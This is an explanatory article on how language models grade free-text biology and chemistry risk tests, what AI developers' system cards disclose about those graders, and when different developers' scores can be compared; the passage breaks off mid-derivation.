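# Language models as graders of free-text biology and chemistry risk tests, and whether different developers' scores can be compared

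## How a language model grades a written laboratory answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory work to people who have never done any. This is mostly good for students and scientists, but the same help could also reach someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon, so AI developers and government institutes test how much help the models can give. Many leading companies have committed to regular testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, cites the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of these tests ask for long written answers, such as a laboratory procedure or a fix for a failed experiment, and another language model often marks them.

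Testers want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, for example with internet search alone. The direct way to measure it is a human uplift study, in which one group works on a task with the model, a second group works on the same task with only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run several. In one of them, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions), with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

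Such studies can take weeks and be expensive, and new models come out faster than anyone can run the studies. Most testing therefore puts questions directly to the model, without human participants.

### Why multiple choice is not enough

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because a few lines of code can check the answer. But a model can reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* when explaining why AISI relies more on open questions. Wrong options can also contain accidental clues, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that multiple-choice results may correlate poorly with results on open-ended tests. People working in a laboratory also don't have a list of options to choose from. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use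 Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks have become too easy to provide information about what newer models can do.

Some test designers have found that multiple-choice questions can be harder than free-text versions when the number of correct options is unstated. In a free-text version, the model answers in its own words and can cover gaps in its knowledge with fluent writing.

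*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, gives AISI's fuller case for long answers. They want a test that policymakers can interpret, that resembles real use, and that testers can run quickly on each new model. Uplift studies meet the first two requirements but are too slow to meet the third. Short questions are quick to run, but they mainly test what a model knows, and guiding someone through an experiment also involves planning which method to use, what order to do things in, and what to try when a step fails. So AISI gives the model a high-level goal and asks for complete instructions. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with about 300 for an ordinary open question, and an expert would need several hours to write a perfect one.

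The case is persuasive but limited, as Pencharz and colleagues concede. Much of the difficulty of laboratory work is in trial and error, which a written plan does not involve. They say it is unclear whether a high score predicts help in the laboratory.

Free-text items vary in scope. A troubleshooting question describes a failed or odd result and asks for the probable cause and a remedy. AISI's open questions, which include many of these, draw answers of 100 to 400 words. A protocol task asks for the whole procedure. A planning question asks the model to design an experiment, choose the next one, or find what is missing or out of order in an existing plan. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI has used long-form biology questions with detailed rubrics and a model grader. Troubleshooting questions tend to be the easiest to mark because there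 is often one main cause to find, whereas a protocol can be right in dozens of ways. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built on scientists' requests to AI agents, notes that designs of this kind are closer to real scientific work but lack a clean answer key.

### From question to score

Most tests of dangerous knowledge are secret, so it is easier to see how grading works in a harmless one. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks built from changes that scientists made to published protocols during ordinary laboratory work. The model under test receives a scientist's question and the published protocol, then writes an answer.

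The grader also needs something to mark the answer against. Sivakumar and colleagues use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They derived it from what the scientist changed, and experts with PhDs then reviewed it. Other tests use a reference answer. In a sample prompt from McCaslin and colleagues, the grader matches each step of the response to the nearest step of a "gold standard" protocol and awards a point if the content and level of detail agree.

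A program then combines the instructions, question, rubric and answer into one prompt for the grader. In their sample prompt, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen instruct the grader to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive, accept synonyms, and reason step by step before choosing a grade of correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. The instructions matter a good deal. For example, an instruction not to be pedantic will raise some scores.

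With a rubric, the grader usually gives a verdict on one criterion at a time. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, makes a separate call to the grader for each criterion, so that a good impression on one is less likely to affect the verdict on the next. The simplest verdict is met or not met. Sivakumar and colleagues allow 0, 1 or 2, with 1 for partial credit. Finer scales carry more information, but graders apply them less reliably. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a model marking students' short science answers matched the reference labels 76% of the time with two possible grades and 57% with five. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), dropping the middle grade from a three-level scale raised agreement with human markers by about 20 percentage points.

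The verdicts then become a number. In the usual formula,

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights),

where w is a criterion's weight and v is the verdict on it: 1 for met, 0 for not met, 0.5 for partial credit where the scale has it. A rubric can give a bad mistake a negative weight, which subtracts points, and Rao and Callison-Burch cut the result off at 0 and 1.

Finally, the testers average scores over questions and repeated runs. Models answer differently each time, so Sivakumar and colleagues collect ten answers to every question, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collect five. Graders' scores also vary, so Pencharz and colleagues run the grader ten times on each answer and take the median. This reduces the effect of a grader's random errors but doesn't correct a grader that consistently scores too high.

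### A worked example: a PCR with no product

Suppose a student wants to copy part of a tomato gene by PCR (polymerase chain reaction), a routine method that multiplies a chosen piece of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. Two short strands called primers mark the ends of the piece. In every cycle the primers have to stick to the sample DNA, and the temperature of this step is called the annealing temperature. The student uses a standard enzyme and primers with melting temperatures of 58 and 59 °C, and sets the annealing temperature to 68 °C. No product appears, but a normally reliable control reaction with other primers gives a clear result in the same run. The question is what went wrong and what to do next.

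A model answers:

> The annealing temperature is probably too high, so the primers aren't sticking to the DNA. Your control worked, which means the enzyme and the machine are fine. I'd lower the annealing temperature and run it again. If you still see nothing, I'd check how much DNA you have and how clean it is, because leaf extracts often carry compounds that block the enzyme.

The grader goes through a five-criterion rubric:

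| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the annealing temperature as too high for these primers | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Gives a workable new temperature (about 53–55 °C) or proposes testing a range | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Uses the control to rule out the enzyme and the machine | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Suggests checking the amount or purity of the sample DNA | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Adds a reaction without DNA to the repeat, to detect contamination | 1 | Not met | 0 |

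The answer earns 8 of 12 points, or 67%.

That score depends on how the grader judges the second criterion, because the answer recommends a lower temperature without giving one. A more lenient grader might accept "lower the annealing temperature" as sufficient, which would raise the score to 11 of 12, or 92%. Changing the grader has also shifted scores in a real evaluation. Sivakumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as their grader, then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks with an identical prompt. The average score rose from 41.4% to 47.1%.

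The strictness of the rubric and its scoring rule can change the score even more, with the same grader. Half credit for the vague advice gives 9.5 of 12, or 79%. Pencharz and colleagues use a kind of ladder for their main score, in which an answer must satisfy everything on one rung before it can move to the next. If the five PCR criteria were five rungs in the order of the table, the answer would pass only the first and score 20%. AISI's testers also award partial credit, so that one early omission does not hide everything an answer got right.

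A grader may also score text from its own model family higher than equally good text from another developer's model. If it did so here, two answers with the same gap on the second criterion could receive scores 25 points apart.

### Overall marks and head-to-head comparisons

A grader could also skip the list and give the PCR answer one overall mark, such as 7 out of 10. This is quick and allows credit for merits that the rubric's writer did not anticipate. But a reader cannot tell why the answer lost three points, and testers cannot find out which judgements the grader gets wrong. With separate criteria, testers can compare the grader's verdicts with an expert's line by line. AISI's ladder is between the two approaches, with a single mark from 0 to 10 and written conditions for each level.

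The other option is to show the grader two answers and ask which is better. Deng and colleagues cite research in which such comparisons agreed with human judgement more closely than direct scores did. They also cite a study in which "null models", programs that return the same fixed text whatever the question, achieved high win rates on some automatic tests. A more basic drawback for risk testing is that a comparison only ranks the two answers, so a useless protocol can win if the other is also useless. A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know whether its instructions would work.

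### Why not use experts?

Evaluators use language models as graders mostly because expert marking takes too many hours. Sivakumar and colleagues tested nine models on 149 tasks with ten attempts each, which makes 13,410 answers. At eight minutes per answer, the figure in an invented sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, a single expert would need almost 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, and would have to start again with the next batch of models. Code that checks for fixed answers can't replace the expert. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data analysis, uses a model grader partly because the same analysis can follow many valid routes. Security is another reason in real risk tests, because the answers may contain usable instructions and every extra person on a marking panel would read them.

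Model graders are fairly good on average, but their accuracy on individual answers varies a lot. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found that their grader matched experts on protocols for common laboratory techniques, though they call the finding preliminary and want a more rigorous study. For *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that turns imperfect protocols into machine-executable ones, two experts independently re-marked 30% of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their overall scores differed from the model grader's by less than two percentage points on every task. This is good evidence that the averages are accurate, but weak evidence about individual answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Model graders do less well on single verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch had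 Gemini 3 Flash mark college chemistry answers, and it matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 criterion decisions, or 80.7% after they added five graded examples to the prompt.

The most worrying result comes from AISI's own harmless test task, which asks for instructions to engineer a pesticide-resistant petunia. Experts re-marked a small subset of the answers that the model grader had passed as feasible, and they downgraded more than 70% of them. Often the grader had accepted a generic vector (the DNA carrier that delivers the new gene) where the rubric required a named one. The PCR example showed the same problem with a temperature. The sample was small and the models date from late 2024, so the 70% should not be read as a current error rate. But the experts used the same rubric as the grader, so it is hard to attribute the gap to their personal preferences.

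Pencharz and colleagues list other weaknesses in their grader. It sometimes credited an answer with information the answer did not contain, and it could not check facts. It also marked down valid methods missing from the rubric, whereas an expert free to use judgement could recognise them as good. Because experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use them mainly to check the grader. For a new AI system, they typically have experts mark 50 answers per question set and compare the experts' grades with the grader's. AISI has also tested the instructions for a few protocols in a real laboratory.

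## Which tests are graded by models, and what developers disclose about the grader

AISI was able to be open about its grader's mistakes partly because its example task was about a petunia. AI developers' tests are closer to dangerous work, and developers tend to publish less about them. They report their results in system cards (also called model cards or model reports), the documents a company releases with a new model to describe its safety testing. Anyone comparing two developers' scores has to work from these cards, which can omit even who or what graded the answers.

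### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four tests of whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, a level of capability OpenAI calls "High". Two of the tests are multiple choice, and two ask for short written answers.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended began as a multiple-choice set by FutureHouse, a research organisation. The question writers put a serious error into a common published protocol, described what happened when someone followed it, and asked how to fix the procedure. The PCR problem in the previous section is similar. OpenAI took 108 of these questions and removed the answer options to make them harder and more realistic. It gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The 80th percentile of their scores, 54%, is an "indicative threshold", meaning a higher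 score counts as a sign of High capability. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct answers.

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI wanted material that no model could have read online. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as genetics and microbiology wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, and had to change at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, each involving a realistic mistake, such as homogenising a sample badly, and a description of the failed result. Other experts reviewed the 156 questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a human baseline. Their 80th percentile was 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as correct. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on two or three scores, so one unusually good expert could move it by several points.

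OpenAI does not say who or what grades the answers to either test. The grader is probably a language model, given how often the company reruns the tests, but that is a guess.

The omission matters most for ProtocolQA, the only one of the four High tests on which Astra stayed below the threshold. Astra falls 8.6 percentage points short even when refusals are counted as correct. If each question is marked either right or wrong, a grader that accepted ten more of the 108 answers would close the gap. Changing the grader in BenchBench-Protocol moved the average by almost six points, so a shift of this size is plausible. It would also help to know whether the same grader marked the 19 scientists. A lenient grader that marked both would have raised the scientists' scores as well as Astra's, and much of the error would cancel out. But if people marked the scientists and a model marked Astra, the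 score and the threshold may not be on the same scale.

OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point where scores are too high to separate newer models, and is considering retiring it. Yet Astra's unadjusted score is below 50%. Refusals may account for many of the lost points, or some answer keys may reject good answers, which would prevent any model from scoring much higher. Readers could begin to tell these explanations apart if they knew how the grading worked.

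OpenAI used to report a test with much longer answers. Its card for o3, a model released in April 2025, included "long-form biorisk questions" that it developed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes these questions, which have detailed rubrics and a model grader. They are missing from the biology tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and from the Astra card. Both cards have ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench instead. Short troubleshooting answers are easier to grade, but they test much less of the planning that AISI wanted to assess when it asked for complete instructions.

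OpenAI has mostly stopped using written answers in tests for its higher capability level, "Critical". Instead, the model predicts laboratory measurements, such as how changing a single amino acid affects a human protein, and a formula, rather than a grader's judgment, scores the predictions against unpublished experimental data. OpenAI is also retiring an older test in which models designed DNA sequences and a neural network called BPNet predicted how well each design would work. The company objects that a high score shows agreement with BPNet, which may not mean the designs would work in the laboratory, and that a strong model might be copying BPNet's mistakes. The same concerns apply when a language model grades written protocols.

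### Anthropic, Google and the others

Anthropic has kept tests that require long answers. The main one is a set of long-form virology tasks written by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The tasks appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and have their own sections in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The tasks also appear in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of that card, lists them among "automated" evaluations and reports model scores from 0.79 to 1.00. "Automated" suggests that software marks the answers, but that software could be a language model, ordinary code or both. Scores this close to the maximum are hard to interpret without knowing the grader, because the models may be excellent at the tasks or the grader may pass answers that an expert would fail, as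 AISI's did with the petunia. Finding out which is true would require comparing the grader's marks with those of experts.

Anthropic also runs trials with people. In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, summarised in *Section 2*, participants who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the group with the strongest form of assistance. In trials like this, a person or a model still has to read the participants' work and decide what counts as a critical failure.

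The conclusions in Anthropic's more recent system cards mainly compare a new model with the company's earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests of chemical and biological weapons capabilities, among others, and concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons can work fairly well with an imperfect grader. If the same lenient grader marks both models, it raises both scores, and the difference between them may still be about right. This may be one reason developers feel little pressure to describe their graders, as the details matter much more to an outsider comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

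Google's tests have posed less of a grading problem because the benchmarks in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, were multiple choice. But Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk had saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them.

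### Very little chemistry

Companies usually put chemical and biological risks in one category but test almost only biology. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it prioritizes biology tests, and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. None of its High or Critical tests is about chemical weapons.

Anthropic covers chemistry separately but briefly. The contents list of its Opus 4.6 card places the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks on page 169, the same page where the biology section starts. The biology results begin two pages later and run for several pages. The Opus 4.5 card is arranged the same way. *Section 2* reports that two experts probed Mythos Preview for chemical risks by hand.

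The only benchmark with a chemistry part in the spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cards was WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. None of the free-text tests described here covers chemistry, so there are no model-graded chemistry scores to compare between developers. A grader that works for biology also may not work for chemistry. The closest evidence, Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of a model grader with human verdicts on college chemistry answers, is not very reassuring.

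### What the cards contain

The table lists the main free-text tests. "Not stated" means that OpenAI omits the detail from the biology and chemistry section of the Astra card. The two older tests are included to show who wrote them and what format they use, and a dash in their rows does not indicate whether the developer disclosed the detail.

| Test | Author | Items | Answer format | Who or what grades | Grader model named | Agreement with experts | Human baseline |
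|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (OpenAI, 2026) | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 108 | Short answer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 19 PhD scientists; 80th percentile 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI, 2026) | OpenAI, with PhD scientists | 156 | Short answer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 12 PhD experts; 80th percentile 36.4% |
| Long-form biorisk questions (OpenAI, 2025) | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | – | Long answer | A language model | – | – | – |
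| Long-form virology tasks (Anthropic, 2025–26) | SecureBio | – | Long answer | "Automated" | – | – | – |

For the two current OpenAI tests, the table is complete for the questions and the human experts but has no information about the grader.

### What a good report would disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has specific requirements for graders. The standard has 28 criteria in all, and 23 outside experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts. A developer earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for giving everything. Three of the criteria apply when a model does the marking:

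| | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | Name the base model | Also state whether anyone fine-tuned or otherwise modified it, and describe the changes |
| The process | Briefly describe the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judges an answer | Also give an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and state whether the grader marked each answer more than once and how the scores were combined |
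| Validation | State whether anyone compared the grader with human experts, with another grader or with nothing; if with experts, give their number and qualifications | Also give a statistic for the agreement, and state whether it covers all the answers or only some; if there was no validation, explain why |

The sample texts that come with the criteria are short, so length is a weak reason for leaving this information out. The validation sample reports in two sentences that three microbiologists with PhDs re-marked 192 of 1,920 answers, chosen at random, that their marks had a correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's, and that they found no egregious errors.

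STREAM also gives credit only for information in the card itself, not in a separate paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place. The missing details may be public elsewhere, so a low STREAM score does not prove that a developer is keeping something secret.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a bad test can score well. A developer that said it did not validate its grader because it ran out of time would earn full credit for validation. This is defensible, since the admission is useful to readers, but it means that a STREAM score does not measure the quality of the grader.

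The choice of agreement statistic matters too. STREAM suggests three, among them Cohen's kappa and the Spearman correlation. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose an expert and a model grader each mark 70% of the criteria in a set of PCR answers as met, and they agree on 80% of their verdicts. If both had marked criteria at random at those rates, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

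The Spearman correlation only compares rankings. If an expert gives three answers 40, 55 and 70 points and the grader gives them 60, 75 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the grader's marks are all 20 points too high. A developer could therefore get full credit under STREAM with a statistic that cannot detect leniency. The average difference between the grader's marks and the experts' marks would be more useful for comparing developers, but STREAM's criteria do not include it.

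### The audit of three cards from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which they had helped to write, to the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three companies had published these cards before the standard existed.

To limit the effect of personal judgement, two of the three reviewers separately compared the card with each criterion for most of the tests and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini, only one reviewer did this initial assessment. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting in the few cases where discussion failed. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections, but still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their ratings.

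No test met much more than half of the criteria that applied to it. In OpenAI's o3 card, ProtocolQA at least partially met 11 of 20 criteria and the long-form biorisk questions only 8 of 22, even though the long-form test has the longest answers, is the hardest to mark and most needs explanation. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

These counts are a rough measure. A criterion that a card half met counts the same as one it fully met, and all criteria count equally, so a card could do well overall and contain nothing about its grader. Reed and colleagues rate each criterion, including the three on model graders, in an accompanying spreadsheet, but in the paper itself they focus on other gaps. None of the three cards had an example question, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete account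 of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

The companies often had different strengths. All three used some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, but only Google gave confidence intervals for its scores, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partially met by at least one card. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve quickly by copying one another.

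They also give an example of how a scoring choice can mislead a reader. In the o3 card, OpenAI asked for the single correct option on the virology test, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder rule that requires a model to pick every correct option and no wrong ones. When it tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the card would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. No grader was involved here, and free-text tests involve many more scoring choices like this one.

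*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online essay, argues that companies usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety. It also argues that their tests draw out too little of what the models can do, and that companies don't share enough for outsiders to tell how serious this problem is. Readers need to know how a score was produced before they can judge whether it supports the company's conclusion.

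### Have the cards improved since?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. OpenAI's Astra card, published almost a year after their audit, partly supports this. It gives the number of questions in each High test, the backgrounds of the people who wrote TroubleshootingBench, the size of each free-text test's expert baseline and the threshold OpenAI compares the score with. OpenAI has also switched to SecureBio's harder scoring rule for the virology questions.

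The marking of free-text answers is the exception. The Astra card's entries for ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench would score zero on STREAM's three criteria for model graders, and also on the equivalent criteria for human graders if experts did the marking. The card may disclose less about grading than the o3 card did. McCaslin and colleagues cite the o3 card as an example of a report that relies on model grading, so in 2025 a reader could at least tell that a model was involved. That may have been clear only for the long-form questions, and the information may have been lost when those questions were dropped.

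OpenAI discloses much more about grading in the cybersecurity part of the same card. It says the public grader for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably determine whether a model had exploited the intended flaw, so the company had another AI agent check the attempts and reported the improvement to the test's maintainers. OpenAI also says that to pass a second cybersecurity test, a model must retrieve a secret code from the target, and an AI judge must confirm that it did so by the intended route.

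The health tests in the GPT-5.5 card are another example, and they are closer to the biology tests because they also use rubrics for free-text answers. OpenAI warns that a model can gain points by writing more, since longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric's criteria, so it adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI mentions no such adjustment for the biology tests in the Astra card. Short troubleshooting answers may not need one, but readers can't check this.

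In the part of the Astra card about harmful requests, OpenAI also cautions that graders and other details of measurement change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. This caution should apply at least as strongly to comparisons between different companies' scores.

### Why developers keep rubrics secret

The most serious reason for not publishing a rubric is that it can be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. A rubric is a kind of answer key. The one for the PCR question contains the right temperature range and the check that rules out a faulty enzyme. A rubric for a dangerous procedure would likewise list what has to be right and which mistakes would ruin the attempt. McCaslin and colleagues accept this reason and do not penalise a developer for leaving sensitive details out of a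 public card, provided the developer meets a condition described below.

Developers may also have less dramatic reasons for withholding test details. If test questions end up in the text that future models learn from, high scores may reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI stresses that TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not available online, which would be pointless if it then published the answers. Reed and colleagues suggest that some details of testing could help attackers or be commercially valuable, but they are guessing at the companies' motives. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains why it withholds the names of software in which its model found security flaws, but it gives no reason for not describing the biology grader.

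Information hazard is a good reason to keep a rubric secret but a weak reason not to name the grader, because the model's name, the number of times it marked each answer and its agreement with experts contain no biology. Developers can even publish an example question safely if they black out the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study that Reed and colleagues cite. Persaud and colleagues published a study of a grader for dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), with scores for 11 models. A developer might still have a reason to withhold the name, for example if the grader is an unreleased internal model, but could state that reason.

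If details really are dangerous, STREAM requires the developer to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body to confirm in the card what it has seen. SecureBio might be able to do this. In its published principles, it promises to disclose which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how much access it had to the model. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio keeps control of the analysis. SecureBio tested Astra before release, and OpenAI includes the results in the card, but they come from SecureBio's own tests, including World Class Biology. The card's account of that work contains no statement by SecureBio about how OpenAI grades ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench.

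Such a statement would reassure readers that somebody competent had looked at the rubric. To compare two companies' scores, readers would also need to know how many points each company's grader gives above or below what experts would give. A developer could publish that number without revealing any questions.

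## What makes two developers' scores comparable

Suppose one developer reports that its model scored 60% on a set of troubleshooting questions, and another reports 50%. The scores are comparable if the ten-point gap comes from the models and not from how the developers measured them. Rasch measurement theory, a tradition in educational and psychological testing, has a strict version of this requirement called invariance. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes an invariant test as one that works the same way regardless of who rates, what they rate and which questions make up the scale.

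That is a high standard, and some comparisons need to meet only part of it. Ranking two developers' models requires the same questions, similar test conditions and a grader that treats both models alike. The grader can be too generous as long as it is equally generous to both. Comparing a model with a human baseline is more demanding, because the grader also has to treat a person's writing and a model's writing alike. Comparing a model with a fixed safety threshold requires the score itself to be right, because there is no second score with the same error to cancel it out.

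Two developers can report scores on the same test but use different questions, because tests sometimes change while keeping their names. World-Class Biology, SecureBio's free-text test, had 70 questions when OpenAI used it in 2025 for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It had 96 in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Part of any difference between scores on the two versions may come from the change in questions.

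### A simple model of a score

For two models that answer the same questions, a rough equation shows what can go wrong in the grading:

score = ability + leniency + family favour + noise.

Ability is the score a reference grader, such as a panel of experts, would give the model on these questions. Leniency is the number of points the grader adds to every model's score, which is negative for a strict grader. Family favour is the number of points the grader adds for models from its own family, beyond what their answers deserve. Noise is variation due to chance, such as which answers the model happened to produce.

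*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) fits a more detailed version of this equation to real judgements. It separates a grader's favour for its own answers from its favour for those of other models in its family, and adds a slope for how strongly the grader's marks respond to quality. In one illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the favour for its own answers is 0.25, so an answer of quality 0.5 receives 0.65 if the grader wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

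The quality term needs an outside reference, which in their study came from trained human raters. A grader that gives its own family the highest marks may be right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave their own work high marks, but the other judges also gave that work high marks. Favouritism can also be invisible in the raw scores. If the grader's family writes worse answers, the extra points may make the models look equal.

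An invented example shows which errors cancel. Two developers, A and B, have models with the same ability, 60 points. A's grader has a leniency of 8 points and gives its own family another 5. B's grader is strict, with a leniency of −4, and gives its own family 2 points. Leaving out noise, the scores are:

| Who marks the answers | Model A | Model B | A's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated grader with a leniency of 8 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
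| A's grader marks both | 73 | 68 | 5 |
| B's grader marks both | 56 | 58 | −2 |
| Each developer uses its own grader | 73 | 58 | 15 |

When one grader marks both models, its general leniency affects both scores and cancels when the reader subtracts one score from the other. Any extra leniency towards models from the grader's own family affects only one score, so it remains in the difference. When each developer uses its own grader, the graders differ in general leniency, and neither kind of leniency reliably cancels. The two graders could happen to favour their own families equally, but a reader cannot tell from the model cards alone.

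An unrelated grader is therefore the safest choice in the table, although it may be hard to establish that a grader is unrelated. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, even when the judges had not written the answers. A later section covers how large these preferences are.

Researchers who study exams have worked on lenient and strict markers for decades. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for scores from language models. With only two grades, pass and fail, it amounts to

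log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty of the question − severity of the grader,

where severity is the opposite of leniency. Estimating severity separately stops a model with a lenient judge from outranking a better model with a strict one. But the simplest form of the model assumes that a grader is equally severe with everyone. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that comparability may suffer when severity varies with the person being assessed, and family favour is a case of exactly that. The method also needs some overlap, such as answers that both graders have marked. Two model cards with different graders and no shared answers don't provide any.

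### From a grader's error rates to a pass rate

A grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Let p be the share of answers that deserve to pass. The grader keeps most of those and adds some false passes from the remaining 1 − p, so

observed pass rate = (share of true passes kept × p) + (false-pass rate × (1 − p)).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this equation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that a raw score from an imperfect grader is usually too high or too low on average, however many answers the grader marks.

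In another invented example, 50 of 100 answers deserve to pass. A careful grader passes 95% of the good answers (47.5) and 5% of the bad ones (2.5), so it reports a pass rate of 50%. This is correct only because the grader wrongly fails as many answers as it wrongly passes. A lenient grader also passes 95% of the good answers but passes 25% of the bad ones (12.5), so it reports 60%. If two developers each used one of these graders on equally good models, their reported pass rates would differ by ten percentage points.

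The size of the error depends on how good the model is:

| True pass rate | Careful grader reports | Lenient grader reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% |

A lenient grader inflates scores more on a hard test than on an easy one, because there are more bad answers for it to wrongly pass. When a model's true score is near the top of the scale, the same grader slightly underrates it, since it has few bad answers to pass and still fails 5% of the good ones. It switches from overrating to underrating at a true pass rate of about 83%. For a grader that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, Lee and colleagues put the switch at 75%.

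This complicates the claim that leniency cancels. If one grader marks two models with the same error rates for both, the observed gap is

(share of true passes kept − false-pass rate) × the true gap.

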